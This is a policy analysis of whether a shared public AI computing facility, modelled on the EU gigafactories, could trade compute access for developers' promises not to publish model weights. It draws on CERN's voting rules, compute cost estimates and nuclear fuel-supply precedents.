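CERN can expel a full member that fails to meet its obligations if two-thirds of all members agree. The Convention's expulsion clause doesn't remove the accused state's vote, so in a body of 23, the accused and seven other members could block its expulsion. The votes on Russia and JINR show how much the outcome depends on the voting rule, assuming members would have voted the same way under each rule.

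| Votes needed to exclude | Russia, December 2023 (17 for, 6 abstaining) | JINR, June 2024 (13 of 23 for) |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Stays | Stays |
| Two-thirds of all members | Excluded | Stays |
| More than half of all members | Excluded | Excluded |

A unanimity rule would make expulsion almost impossible, because an accused member could block it with its own vote or an ally's. A simple majority rule would let small contributors expel the state that had paid for most of the machines, and a state that foresaw this might not pay. After CERN's vote, Science4Peace, a group of scientists opposed to the sanctions, asked whether countries would still invest in projects that might later exclude them. The Geneva Observer quotes the group as doubting that China and other countries would still trust organisations like CERN.

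Russia was also an easy case because it had no vote and CERN could absorb the loss of its money. Germany, by contrast, provides about a fifth of CERN's budget. If a state that provided a similar share of an AI facility's budget published a covered model, the other members would have to decide whether to punish it, knowing they might have to replace its contribution. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the other members could not outvote the United States, and they could hardly exclude it from data centres on its own soil.

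CERN's rule on unpaid contributions suggests a way to reduce this pressure. A member automatically loses its vote if its unpaid contributions exceed what it owes for the current year and the year before. The other members can restore the vote by a two-thirds majority if they are satisfied that the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control. A release condition could work the same way. If an independent panel found that a member had broken its promise, the member would be suspended unless two-thirds of the members voted to lift the suspension, so its partners would not have to vote to punish it.

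A powerful funder would try to influence the panel instead. Fixed terms and a budget paid in advance would make this harder, but would not stop a government from threatening to leave. The facility may have to rely on the largest members wanting to keep everyone else in the bargain.

### Training new releasers

Even if every sanction worked, the facility might increase the number of developers able to publish a dangerous model. Newcomers would gain experience of very large training runs and keep it after they left. In the earlier example of ten developers, the chance of at least one release fell from 65 to 19 per cent when eight kept a promise not to publish. If the facility taught three newcomers to train such models, and each later had a one-in-ten chance of publishing, the chance of at least one release would rise to 41 per cent. With eight such newcomers, it would return to 65 per cent.

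The facility could admit only developers that can already train a covered model. This would limit the danger, but it would reserve public computing for the companies that need it least and disappoint the poorer countries that several proposals for shared facilities are meant to help.

The facility could also offer finished models instead of time on the chips. Members would learn little about training, and the facility could cut off their access at any time. That would suit a hospital or a ministry, and perhaps a government that wants AI services more than an AI industry. A company that wants to build its own models would probably decline, and the bargain is meant to persuade such companies not to release their weights.

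Under monitoring, members could train models at the facility while its operator recorded how much computing each run used and stopped any run that exceeded what the member had declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes sensors attached to the chips as one way to measure computing use. Members would worry about their trade secrets, especially if competitors used the same site. Monitoring also cannot prevent engineers from taking what they have learned to another cluster.

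Keeping the weights on site goes further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the centre closely. The member could train its model and serve customers from the facility but could not copy the weights. This would greatly strengthen the facility's sanctions, because a suspended member would lose the use of the model as well as the machines. Petropoulos and colleagues, also concerned about security, propose that their European institution do some research with in-house teams alongside its open collaborations.

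This arrangement demands the most of the member, which would depend on the facility for as long as it sold the model. The facility, in turn, would have to set aside chips to run the model. Locking the weights would also be hard to reconcile with the exclusive control that EuroHPC promises gigafactory users over their models. The contract would have to specify who owns the model if the member leaves, since a developer that has spent a year training a model will not accept losing it over a disputed test result.

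## How much computing could be offered, and what is it worth?

A developer that promises to keep its best models' weights private gives up something valuable, so the facility needs enough computing to make up for it. The EU gigafactories are the best case for estimating how much could be offered, because their tender documents state minimum sizes and budgets. The sites will be very large by European standards, but in the first years public buyers will control only about a tenth of the capacity. The rest will belong to private consortia, which have little reason to offer it to developers in return for keeping weights private.

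### Seven sites, at opening and at full size

EuroHPC JU measures the sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful machine in Europe's existing network of AI factories, has about 24,000. A medium gigafactory will therefore open at roughly JUPITER's size and won't reach three times that size until the second phase.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
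|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase (at most) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Member states must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU information site, this is expected to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The EU has firmly committed only the first €1 billion. A consortium may build more than the minimum but will not receive more EU money for it.

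### What the public money buys

In the first phase, the EU and the states will together pay about €2 billion over five years, or €400 million a year. If an H100-equivalent costs €2 an hour, that buys 200 million hours a year. A chip running continuously provides 8,760 hours a year, so the public buyers could use about 22,800 chips across all seven sites. That is about 10 per cent of the 220,000 minimum, and slightly less than JUPITER's capacity.

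The EU may pay a site no more than 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a medium site has to spend about €590 million on equipment to receive the full €100 million. With the states' contribution, public payments could equal 34 per cent of the equipment's cost. But at €2 an hour, those payments would buy only 9 per cent of a medium site's time over the five years, because an hourly price also covers electricity, buildings, staff, interest and profit. If the public buyers owned a third of the machines instead, they would have more than three times as many hours to offer, though they would also have to pay to run the machines.

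Governments could buy more computing time in the second phase. If they paid all €10 billion over the same five years, they would get a billion hours a year at €2 an hour, or about 19 per cent of the seven sites' capacity at full size. But the funding depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed.

### Rental prices in 2026

A price of €2 an hour was realistic in early 2026 but looks low by the end of the year. The rate for a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, or about €2 if a euro buys $1.15, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the going rate was $2.95 by 28 November.

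There is no single market price for renting an H100 chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual deals in mid-October, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The largest cloud companies charge much more. For AWS, Amazon's cloud business, IntuitionLabs lists $5.97 an hour for capacity reserved and paid for in advance, and $6.88 on demand.

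Newer chips matter more for the gigafactories, because EuroHPC wants consortia to install the latest hardware. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, rents for $9.52 an hour. It does about 2.25 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the same amount of computing as one H100 provides costs about $4.23 an hour on a B200. The table shows what €400 million a year would buy at each of these prices.

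| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Hours a year | Chips running all year | Share of 220,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 (assumed) | 200 million | 22,800 | 10% |
| $2.74 (deals, October) | 168 million | 19,200 | 9% |
| $2.95 (late November) | 156 million | 17,800 | 8% |
| $3.53 (advertised, October) | 130 million | 14,900 | 7% |
| $4.23 (B200, converted) | 109 million | 12,400 | 6% |
| $5.97 (AWS, reserved) | 77 million | 8,800 | 4% |

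The conversion from B200s is rough because customers are evidently paying for more than operations per second. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at arithmetic but has more memory, and it rents for $6.88, more than twice the H100's price. Reports also differ on how far prices have risen, even when they use the same data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases since January of 160 per cent for the H200 and 35 per cent for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143 and 54 per cent.

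EuroHPC should get lower prices than these, since it is asking for the discounts that very large, long-term customers get. Its contracts also protect it against further increases, because the price per unit of performance in the second phase cannot exceed the price in the original bid. If a consortium bids €2 an hour and the market price then rises to €4, every hour that EuroHPC gives a developer will be worth twice what it cost. Bidders will probably raise their prices to cover this risk.

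### Managed services

The public buyers are renting services along with the chips, and EuroHPC divides these services into three layers. The first is managed access to the hardware, for expert teams that bring their own software. The second adds ready-made tools for building and training models. The third is finished AI services, such as hosted models that a ministry can use without any expertise. In the first contracts, the third layer accounts for half of the public buyers' computing time at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones.

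That leaves about 56 per cent of the public time for training, if time is divided among the sites in the same way as money. At €2 an hour, this is 112 million hours a year, or 12,800 chips running all year. The true figure is probably lower, because the managed services in the upper layers cost more than bare chips. Later contracts can change the mix, so governments could move more of their time into training if they wanted to bargain with it.

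A developer of frontier models would mostly want the first layer. EuroHPC may take its computing time at that layer, but it pays the second-layer price either way. The public would therefore pay for tools the developer already has, and the access would be worth less to the developer than it cost the public.

### From chip-hours to models

An H100 can sustain about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during a long training run, so a run of 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 35 million chip-hours. That costs about €70 million at €2 an hour, or about $102 million at the late-November price. The 112 million chip-hours available for training would cover three such runs a year.

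That is a large run by the standards of open models whose developers have published figures. Meta reported 31 million H100-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours for its V3 model, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Judging by its published size and training data, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 2 million hours. Newer models have probably taken more, partly because developers now do much more reinforcement learning after the initial training.

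The public share looks generous, since it would cover about 40 training runs like V3's a year. But a capable team can do without it, because 2.8 million hours at $2.95 an hour cost about $8 million, which a well-funded start-up can pay itself. DeepSeek's figure for the hours leaves out earlier research and experiments, and a company also needs chips to serve a model once people use it. A developer would probably value help with those costs more than a single free training run.

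Timing matters as well as quantity. At one large site, the public buyers would have about 24 million chip-hours a year for training, so a run of 35 million chip-hours would use almost a year and a half of their allowance. The same run would take ten weeks on 20,000 chips at once, but the consortium does not guarantee a block of that size.

Governments are also unlikely to give all their training time to a few developers when universities and small firms are waiting for it. If they set aside a quarter of it for members that accept a release condition, and four developers joined, each would receive 7 million hours a year, worth about $21 million at the November price. Over five years, each developer would receive enough time for one large training run.

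### Beside private clusters

Several AI companies already have more than this. Elon Musk's xAI said in 2025 that its first data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 Nvidia chips, nearly as many as the minimum for all seven gigafactories combined when they open. At full size, the seven sites must together be able to supply at least 930 megawatts to their computers. In July 2025 Meta announced a single American site of about 1,000 megawatts.

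The difference in funding is just as large. Musk says SpaceX has secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its AI data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. EuroHPC expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so that debt would pay for seven or eight of them. The debt is also about 17 times what the EU and its member states have promised to spend in the first phase. A share of the public computing time would be a minor convenience for a company that can borrow this much.

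Even a mid-sized European developer might not find the offer large. Domyn's own 5,760 Blackwell chips, if they are comparable to B200s, provide as much computing as about 13,000 H100s, slightly more than all the public training time at the seven sites. Under a release condition, such a company would have to accept limits on releasing every model it trains on its own machines in return for a fraction of that public time.

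The offer would help most the companies and institutes that know how to train a strong model but have only a few thousand chips, because it could multiply their computing capacity, at least for a few months. Recruiting them also carries the greatest risk of creating new organizations that could release a strong model's weights.

### When a developer would accept

A developer should accept if access is worth more to it than publishing. Let *V* be the value of the access when it arrives, *t* the number of years until then, and *r* the return that the developer could earn each year on other uses of its money. Let *w* be the chance that the funder withdraws the offer, *C* the cost of working in a shared facility, and *G* what the developer would gain by publishing instead of keeping its models closed. With *C* and *G* in today's money, the developer accepts if

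(1 − *w*) × *V* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* − *C* > *G*.

Suppose a developer is promised 35 million chip-hours in two years' time, worth $102 million at the November price. If it wants a return of 25 per cent a year, the promise is worth $65 million today. A one-in-five risk that the offer will be withdrawn reduces this to $52 million. If adapting to the facility costs $10 million, about $42 million is left, and the developer will refuse if publishing its weights would bring it more than that. These inputs are invented, but none is extreme, and together they reduce the offer's value by more than half.

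EuroHPC has again postponed the bidding deadline for the large sites, this time to 30 December 2026, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that the Commission expects the first large site to be ready to launch around December 2027. The contracts would allow it to open well into 2028.

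The first phase's €2 billion is a legal commitment, so a developer could plan around it. The second phase's €8 billion is more likely to be withdrawn because it depends on the next EU budget and the consortia's performance. A developer should therefore discount an offer based on that money much more heavily.

*V* also has a ceiling. If a developer can rent the same chips elsewhere, accepting the offer saves it only the rental bill. Free computing is then worth no more to it than the same amount in cash, and usually a little less, because it could spend cash on staff or data. A government that would not pay Mistral €70 million in cash to keep a model's weights private should therefore hesitate before giving it €70 million of computing for the same promise.

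The facility may not be needed. A funder could instead pay a developer's bills at commercial cloud companies month by month, and stop if the developer released a covered model's weights. The funder would keep most of the leverage that comes from controlling access, and could start immediately instead of waiting until 2028. But it would not control the machines directly, so it would lose the option of monitoring training or locking the weights on site. European governments also want data centres in Europe for reasons unrelated to open release, and paying cloud bills would not give them any.

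*G* is smallest for developers that never seriously meant to publish, so they will be the first to accept, and the facility will give them computing for withholding weights they would have withheld anyway. Limiting the offer to companies with a record of open release would exclude many of them. But a developer could then qualify by first publishing a strong model or two, which is the behaviour the funders want to discourage.

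### Chips that money cannot buy

The ceiling no longer applies when a developer cannot get chips at the market price. In spring 2026, according to The Technology Express, on-demand rental capacity had sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had machines were keeping them despite rising prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rush for chips to newly funded AI companies, demand for Anthropic's products and the growing use of open models such as GLM and Kimi. Everyone who runs a downloaded model needs chips, so open release makes computing scarcer and an offer of computing more attractive.

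In a shortage, access is worth what the developer could earn with the model, less what it could earn without it. That can be far more than the rent, especially for a start-up that would otherwise miss a year of progress. But access will only be worth this much if the shortage lasts until the facility opens. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that two investors declined to back companies that trade computing capacity, partly because they doubted the shortage would last. New chips normally make older ones cheaper, and if that happens again by 2028, a fixed number of H100-hours will be worth less than it is now.

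Export controls create a more lasting shortage, and there is some evidence of this in China. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a market report from September 2026, gives a top rate of 15.1 yuan per H100-hour, or about $2.16 at seven yuan to the dollar. Surprisingly, this is less than customers pay in the United States. Yet a customer who offered about 15 per cent more for a three-month rental found no machines. SMM concludes that availability now limits deals more than price does.

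The quantities in these reports are far smaller than a frontier training run needs. One customer wanted 16 servers, or 128 chips at the usual eight per server, while a run of 35 million chip-hours that has to finish in four months needs about 12,000 chips. Large Chinese developers buy most of their capacity through long contracts that such reports don't cover, so the reports give little idea of what those developers would pay for a big block of American chips. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives one quote of 3.4 million yuan for a complete H100 server, and cautions that a single quote does not establish a market price.

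The controls may already be affecting releases. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that American limits could delay the next model from the Chinese developer Z.AI into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot AI's releases from six months to a year or more. Both companies publish weights. Access to a large modern cluster could be worth several times its rental price to them because it would prevent these delays.

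This is the strongest case for offering computing instead of cash, but a European facility would have difficulty acting on it. EuroHPC describes the gigafactories as open to users worldwide, subject to screening, though the Regulation may not allow Chinese companies to use them. Sites with American chips must also comply with American restrictions. The offer may also be unwise, because a shortage of computing already slows the release of these models without anyone having to agree to it. Relieving that shortage in return for a promise would replace a physical limit with a contractual one, and a developer could break the promise after training the model.

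### Data, staff, testing and customers

A facility can make its offer more valuable by adding things that developers cannot easily rent, and data may be the best of these. European governments hold court records, health registers and broadcasting archives that no company can buy, and a developer could train on them inside the facility under supervision. Using such data would give the funder another reason to keep the weights private, because models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

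Staff are harder to share than chips, but a small developer might gain more from a year working with expert staff than from another thousand chips. Petropoulos and colleagues want their European institution to have such teams in-house. Under its planned budget, the institution would spend at least 25 times as much each year as governments will pay for gigafactory time in the first phase.

The same blueprint cites DeepSeek's success with modest resources as evidence that the company with the most money will not necessarily win. This is encouraging for Europe, but it also weakens computing as a reward, because the less progress depends on chips, the less a developer will give up to get them. Petropoulos and colleagues add that computing still matters, and the newer training methods they describe can use a great deal of it.

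Independent testing could help a developer sell its models. Petropoulos and colleagues cite a Deloitte finding that organisations that trust AI are 26 per cent more likely to adopt it. This is a correlation, and may arise partly because organisations come to trust what they already use. Still, a hospital choosing between two closed models might well prefer the one a public facility had tested. The third layer of gigafactory services includes tools for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, which would save a small company some legal work.

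Access to customers is probably the most valuable addition to the offer. About 44 per cent of the public time in the first contracts is for finished services, which can include commercial models as well as open ones. At €2 an hour, that is 88 million chip-hours a year for public bodies and small firms to use models that others have trained. If the facility hosted a member's closed model, the member would reach users it might otherwise have attracted through a free download. This would directly make up for part of *G*, whereas free training time only makes the next model cheaper. Rival developers would object to a public body favouring one supplier, so the facility would have to offer every member the same terms.

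### The cost of sharing

Shared machines are less convenient than a developer's own. The gigafactories will schedule public work alongside commercial work, so a developer with a promising result may have to wait weeks for enough chips to pursue it. Frontier developers compete on speed, and the delay can hurt them more than paying for the chips would have. A guaranteed start date would be worth paying for, but the consortium would have to keep machines free beforehand and would charge for the idle time.

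Moving to the facility also takes engineering work. Sites may have different chips, and a training program that runs well on one type can take months to adapt to another. EuroHPC wants every site to be running a European software system within four years of opening. That may reduce dependence on American suppliers, but a developer in the middle of a long project could have to adapt its code to the new system.

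Reporting requirements would also make the offer less valuable, especially to small developers. A public body will regularly monitor what types of user each gigafactory has, and a release condition would add security audits, advance notice of releases and tests of models that the developer trained elsewhere. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team to this work, but a start-up of 40 people would have to take researchers away from its model. Start-ups would otherwise value the computing most, because they have few chips of their own.

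## Have states given up a capability in return for a shared supply before?

No AI developer has yet had to choose between publishing its weights and using a shared facility, but governments have faced a comparable choice about nuclear fuel. Since at least the 1970s, countries that can enrich uranium have offered to supply it to others in the hope that those countries would not learn to enrich it themselves. Most countries with reactors buy fuel or enrichment abroad, but very few have promised not to build their own enrichment plants.

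### One plant, two products

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that splits easily and releases energy. Most reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. An enrichment plant raises the proportion, usually by spinning uranium gas in rows of centrifuges, and its operator can make bomb material by passing the product through the same machines again. A country that enriches uranium to 4 per cent for its reactors has already done about three-quarters of the work of reaching 90. A plant that can fuel one large reactor could instead make material for roughly 20 bombs a year.

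Reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, raises the same problem, and many of the offers have covered both. Nikitin, Andrews and Holt (2011), in *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a report for the US Congress, explain that suppliers generally try to offer other countries an economically attractive alternative to making fuel, and to reassure them that their supply won't be cut off for political reasons. Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, notes that some countries without nuclear weapons, including some that want to abolish them, share the nuclear powers' view that the spread of these plants is a threat.

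### The right that suppliers ran into

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and work towards disarmament. Article IV of the treaty, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, protects every party's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Many governments read this right as including uranium enrichment, though the article does not mention it.

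In 2004, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), asked a group of experts to study shared supply of nuclear fuel. In *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the group considered a rule that only multinational plants could enrich uranium. They concluded that the rule would change the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to every country and came with further disarmament.

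They thought voluntary arrangements were more promising. Suppliers could guarantee enrichment to a government that agreed not to build its own plant, possibly with the IAEA backing the guarantee. The customer would give up such plants for at least as long as the supply contract lasted, and would accept the strictest inspections. Agreeing to a promise with an end date is easier than giving up a right permanently, but it also lets a country buy fuel while it prepares for the contract to end.

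The group said earlier efforts had failed because governments were not worried enough about the spread of weapons, the economic incentives were seldom strong enough, and many countries wanted the prestige and industrial benefits of their own nuclear technology. The market also worked well for most customers, so they had little reason to give anything up for a guaranteed supply. Over two years, for example, one Finnish power station bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies.

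### Washington asks for renunciation

In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that the leading nuclear exporters guarantee fuel at reasonable cost to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Exporters would also refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale, working plant. According to Nikitin and colleagues, many countries without nuclear weapons saw this as an attack on their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and were unwilling to discuss limits on peaceful technology until the nuclear powers made more progress on disarmament.

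The proposal may also have encouraged the spread of enrichment it was meant to prevent. Nobody had defined a "full-scale, functioning" plant, and Nikitin and colleagues write that the delay in defining it appears to have given Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa a reason to pursue enrichment faster, before they could be excluded. Rising uranium prices also gave them a commercial reason, so the proposal was probably not the only cause. Still, if a shared computing facility announced a release condition years before it opened, some developers would probably publish their strongest models in the meantime.

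A less demanding version followed in May 2006, when six governments, including the United States and Russia, proposed backup supplies for countries that were not pursuing enrichment. Customers would not have to renounce anything, but they would lose their eligibility if they started an enrichment programme. Japan objected that even this seemed to deny customers a right. A computing facility could similarly serve developers only while they refrained from publishing covered models, without asking for a promise about the future. However, nothing would bind a developer once its access had ended.

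The US Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, also launched in 2006, returned to the stricter approach. Countries with advanced nuclear industries would lease fuel to others and take responsibility for the used fuel, provided the customers did not enrich or reprocess. Disposal made the offer more valuable, since few countries have anywhere to put used fuel. But voters in the supplier countries did not want other countries' nuclear waste, and it proved hard to decide which countries counted as suppliers. The United States informally counted ten countries with enrichment capability, including Argentina, whose plant had never operated commercially.

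By September 2007, the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership no longer demanded that states give up a capability. Its statement of principles (Global Nuclear Energy Partnership, 2007) assured participants that they "would not give up any rights", and sixteen countries signed it. ElBaradei called this a great improvement, according to International Business Times' *Nations ink deal to provide safer atomic power*, though some developing and industrialised countries still feared for their sovereignty.

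US diplomats reported in a leaked cable from October 2009, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, that having to sign even the softened statement had dissuaded "certain key states" from joining. The partnership dropped the signature requirement, took a new name in 2010 and had 28 participating countries by early 2011. It had grown by asking less of its members, and by then membership did not stop a country from enriching uranium.

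### A fuel bank with no promise attached

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan avoids the argument over enrichment rights. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill a large reactor once or refuel it for about three years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, offered the first $50 million in 2006 on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway had done so by 2009. According to the IAEA, the $150 million covers setting up the bank and running it for at least ten years, while The Times of Central Asia reports twenty years.

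A country can buy from the bank if it has lost its supply for a power station, cannot replace it on the market or through another government, and is complying with a full IAEA inspection agreement. The IAEA also requires the country to pay the full cost of restocking. NTI points out that the country need not have signed the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. The country also does not have to give up enrichment.

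Some developing countries still opposed the plan when the IAEA's board first discussed it in June 2009, because they feared the bank would weaken their legal right to make fuel. In the wider dispute over shared supply, one bloc quoted by NTI rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities because of their "alleged 'sensitivity'". The board approved the bank in December 2010, and it opened nine years later.

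The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that nobody has asked for any of the fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. The bank works like insurance, so going unused does not mean it has failed. An NTI official said the organisation hoped the bank would give countries the confidence not to build enrichment plants, but no country is publicly known to have decided against building one because of it.

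John Ritch, then head of the nuclear industry's trade association, doubted that a country would ever need the IAEA's fuel bank. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* quotes him as saying that nobody had explained why governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments, then supply it through the IAEA. The Arms Control Association (2015) explains that the bank's guarantee is credible only if the IAEA controls the uranium and can release it without the supplier country's consent. An AI facility could hardly offer the same guarantee if it used American chips, which come with US restrictions.

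Russia has set up both a fuel reserve and a jointly owned enrichment company at Angarsk in Siberia. The reserve holds 120 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium for countries that lose their supply, and again they are not asked to give up enrichment. Kazakhstan and Ukraine each took 10 per cent of the company. Under Russia's plan for such centres, partners get fuel services and a share of the profits, but Russia keeps the technology. Partners therefore learn little about enrichment, which makes the arrangement safer but less appealing to countries that want a nuclear industry.

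### The Emirates sign

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of a country that gave up the capability. In a March 2008 policy paper, it said it would forgo enrichment and reprocessing and rely on long-term supplies from abroad. It signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in January 2009, but the two governments soon reopened the text, mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The final version, in U.S. Congress' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), was the first such American agreement in which a partner accepted such a ban. A speaker in U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 111-331* said the ban was "not merely a pledge".

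Under Article 7, the Emirates may not possess enrichment or reprocessing plants or carry out either activity on its territory. If it does, the United States may stop cooperating, demand the return of equipment and material, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The United States would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back. If the breach was not deliberate and could be corrected, the United States would have to try to give the Emirates time to correct it. The agreement lasts 30 years, but the ban continues for as long as any of the equipment or material is still in the country and usable.

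The American commitment is looser. The United States must "endeavor" to take necessary and feasible steps to ensure a reliable supply of fuel, but it does not guarantee delivery. However, the Emirates got access to American nuclear technology and advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain. In December 2009 they ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium, using a design that relies partly on American technology. The last reactor entered commercial operation in 2024.

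Two clauses probably made the promise easier to defend at home. Article 12 preserves both countries' rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the Emirates could say that it had chosen not to use a right rather than lost it. The United States also confirmed that its terms would be no less favourable than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If one of those countries gets a better deal, the Emirates can ask for talks on amending its own.

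A computing facility could offer the same protection to developers that join early, who would otherwise worry that later ones would hold out for better terms. But this would make it harder to offer concessions to the last holdouts, because everyone else could then claim them too. The Emirates' clause only entitles it to consultations, so the United States does not automatically have to match better terms it gives to others.

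The Emirates had no enrichment plant and had announced its policy before the agreement, so its promise can't be attributed to the fuel offer. The United States was largely asking it to confirm what it already intended. The confirmation is still useful because policies change. The Arms Control Association reported in 2009 that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had made similar commitments in preliminary arrangements in 2008, but in January 2025 the Saudi energy minister said that his country would enrich uranium.

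### Iran's share in a French plant

Iran's experience is the most relevant case for a potential member of any shared facility. In 1975 the Shah's government bought into Eurodif, a company that was building an enrichment plant in southern France with money from several countries. Iran held about 10 per cent through a joint company with the French, lent about $1 billion towards construction, and expected a tenth of the plant's output.

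After the 1979 revolution, the new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme and stopped its payments. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused to deliver any. The two governments settled their dispute in 1991, and France repaid the loan with interest. Iran remained a shareholder but never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have often cited this as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign supply, though France could reply that Iran broke the contract first.

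The IAEA's 2005 expert group nevertheless called Eurodif a success. Because all the enrichment took place in France, the partners could buy fuel without acquiring the technology, which limited the risk of its spread. That arrangement also left Iran with no remedy when France refused to supply it. Keeping a developer's weights inside a shared facility would put the developer in the same position as Iran.

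Later proposals would have given Iran a share in production without full control of a plant. Russia offered to enrich uranium jointly on Russian soil, but Iran did not accept. In 2005 President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad proposed letting foreign companies become partners in Iran's programme. In 2008 the former American diplomats William Luers and Thomas Pickering, with the researcher Jim Walsh, suggested a multinational plant inside Iran. Foreign staff in Iran would have made it harder to divert material secretly, but Iran could have expelled them and kept the machines.

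The idea returned in the spring of 2025, when American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium to enrich uranium, which might include Gulf states. They could not agree on where it would do so, because Iran insisted on continuing to enrich at home and the United States wanted Iranian enrichment to end. The talks broke off in June, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

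In 2015, Iran had accepted less sweeping limits in an agreement with six powers. It kept enriching uranium but capped the level at 3.67 per cent and its stock at 300 kilograms, in return for relief from economic sanctions. This was closer in form to a condition on releasing model weights than the Emirates' promise is, because it restricted only capability above a threshold. The United States withdrew in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year.

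### What separated acceptance from refusal

The cases differ in how much each country wanted its own plants, how far it trusted foreign supply and what it got besides fuel.

| Case | Wish for its own enrichment | Trust in outside supply | What came with the fuel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, 2009 | Weak | Fairly high | Access to reactor technology, equal terms with neighbours | Binding promise not to enrich |
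| Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa, after 2004 | Moderate, partly commercial | High, but they feared permanent exclusion from enrichment | Little | Apparently faster pursuit of enrichment |
| Iran, Russian offer | Strong | Low | A share in a plant abroad | No agreement |
| Iran, 2015 | Strong | Low | Relief from sanctions | Limits on enrichment, which lasted about four years |

Whether a state wanted an independent capability seems to have mattered most. The Emirates wanted electricity, which they could generate with imported fuel. Iran wanted enrichment itself, whether for industry, prestige or the option of a weapon, and imported fuel could not replace that. A facility should therefore find out whether a developer publishes weights as a means to something else, such as attracting customers, or values openness for its own sake. In the first case, the facility may be able to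 offer a substitute.

It is hard to tell whether a government distrusts foreign suppliers or simply wants its own enrichment plant, since either would lead it to complain that suppliers are unreliable. Iran might have built centrifuges even if France had delivered its fuel on time, but its complaint was plausible because France had withheld the fuel. Similarly, if a shared computing facility suspended a member over a disputed test, other developers would remember the suspension longer than the details of the dispute.

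Incentives other than the shared supply mattered most where states strongly wanted the capability. Nikitin and colleagues suggested that countries might need incentives outside nuclear energy, and that Iran, for example, might need broader trade benefits. Iran's acceptance of limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 supports this. For an AI company, the equivalent might be access to public customers or data. For a state, it might be trade or security guarantees, which a computing centre could not provide.

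None of these countries closed a working enrichment plant in return for fuel. This seriously limits the precedent, because a developer that already publishes its models resembles a country whose plant is running. Its staff, customers and reputation depend on continuing to publish. The Emirates had no plant to close, so its promise gives little idea of what such a developer would demand.

### Years for a plant, minutes for a download

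Enrichment plants are large and take years to build. Inspectors can count a running plant's centrifuges and measure the uranium going in and out. A government that expels the inspectors still needs time to make enough material for a bomb, though this may take weeks or less if it already has highly enriched uranium. Other countries can use that time to threaten or negotiate, and a supplier can stop deliveries. A developer can publish a model's weights in minutes, so a condition against releasing them depends much more on steps taken beforehand, such as testing and advance notice.

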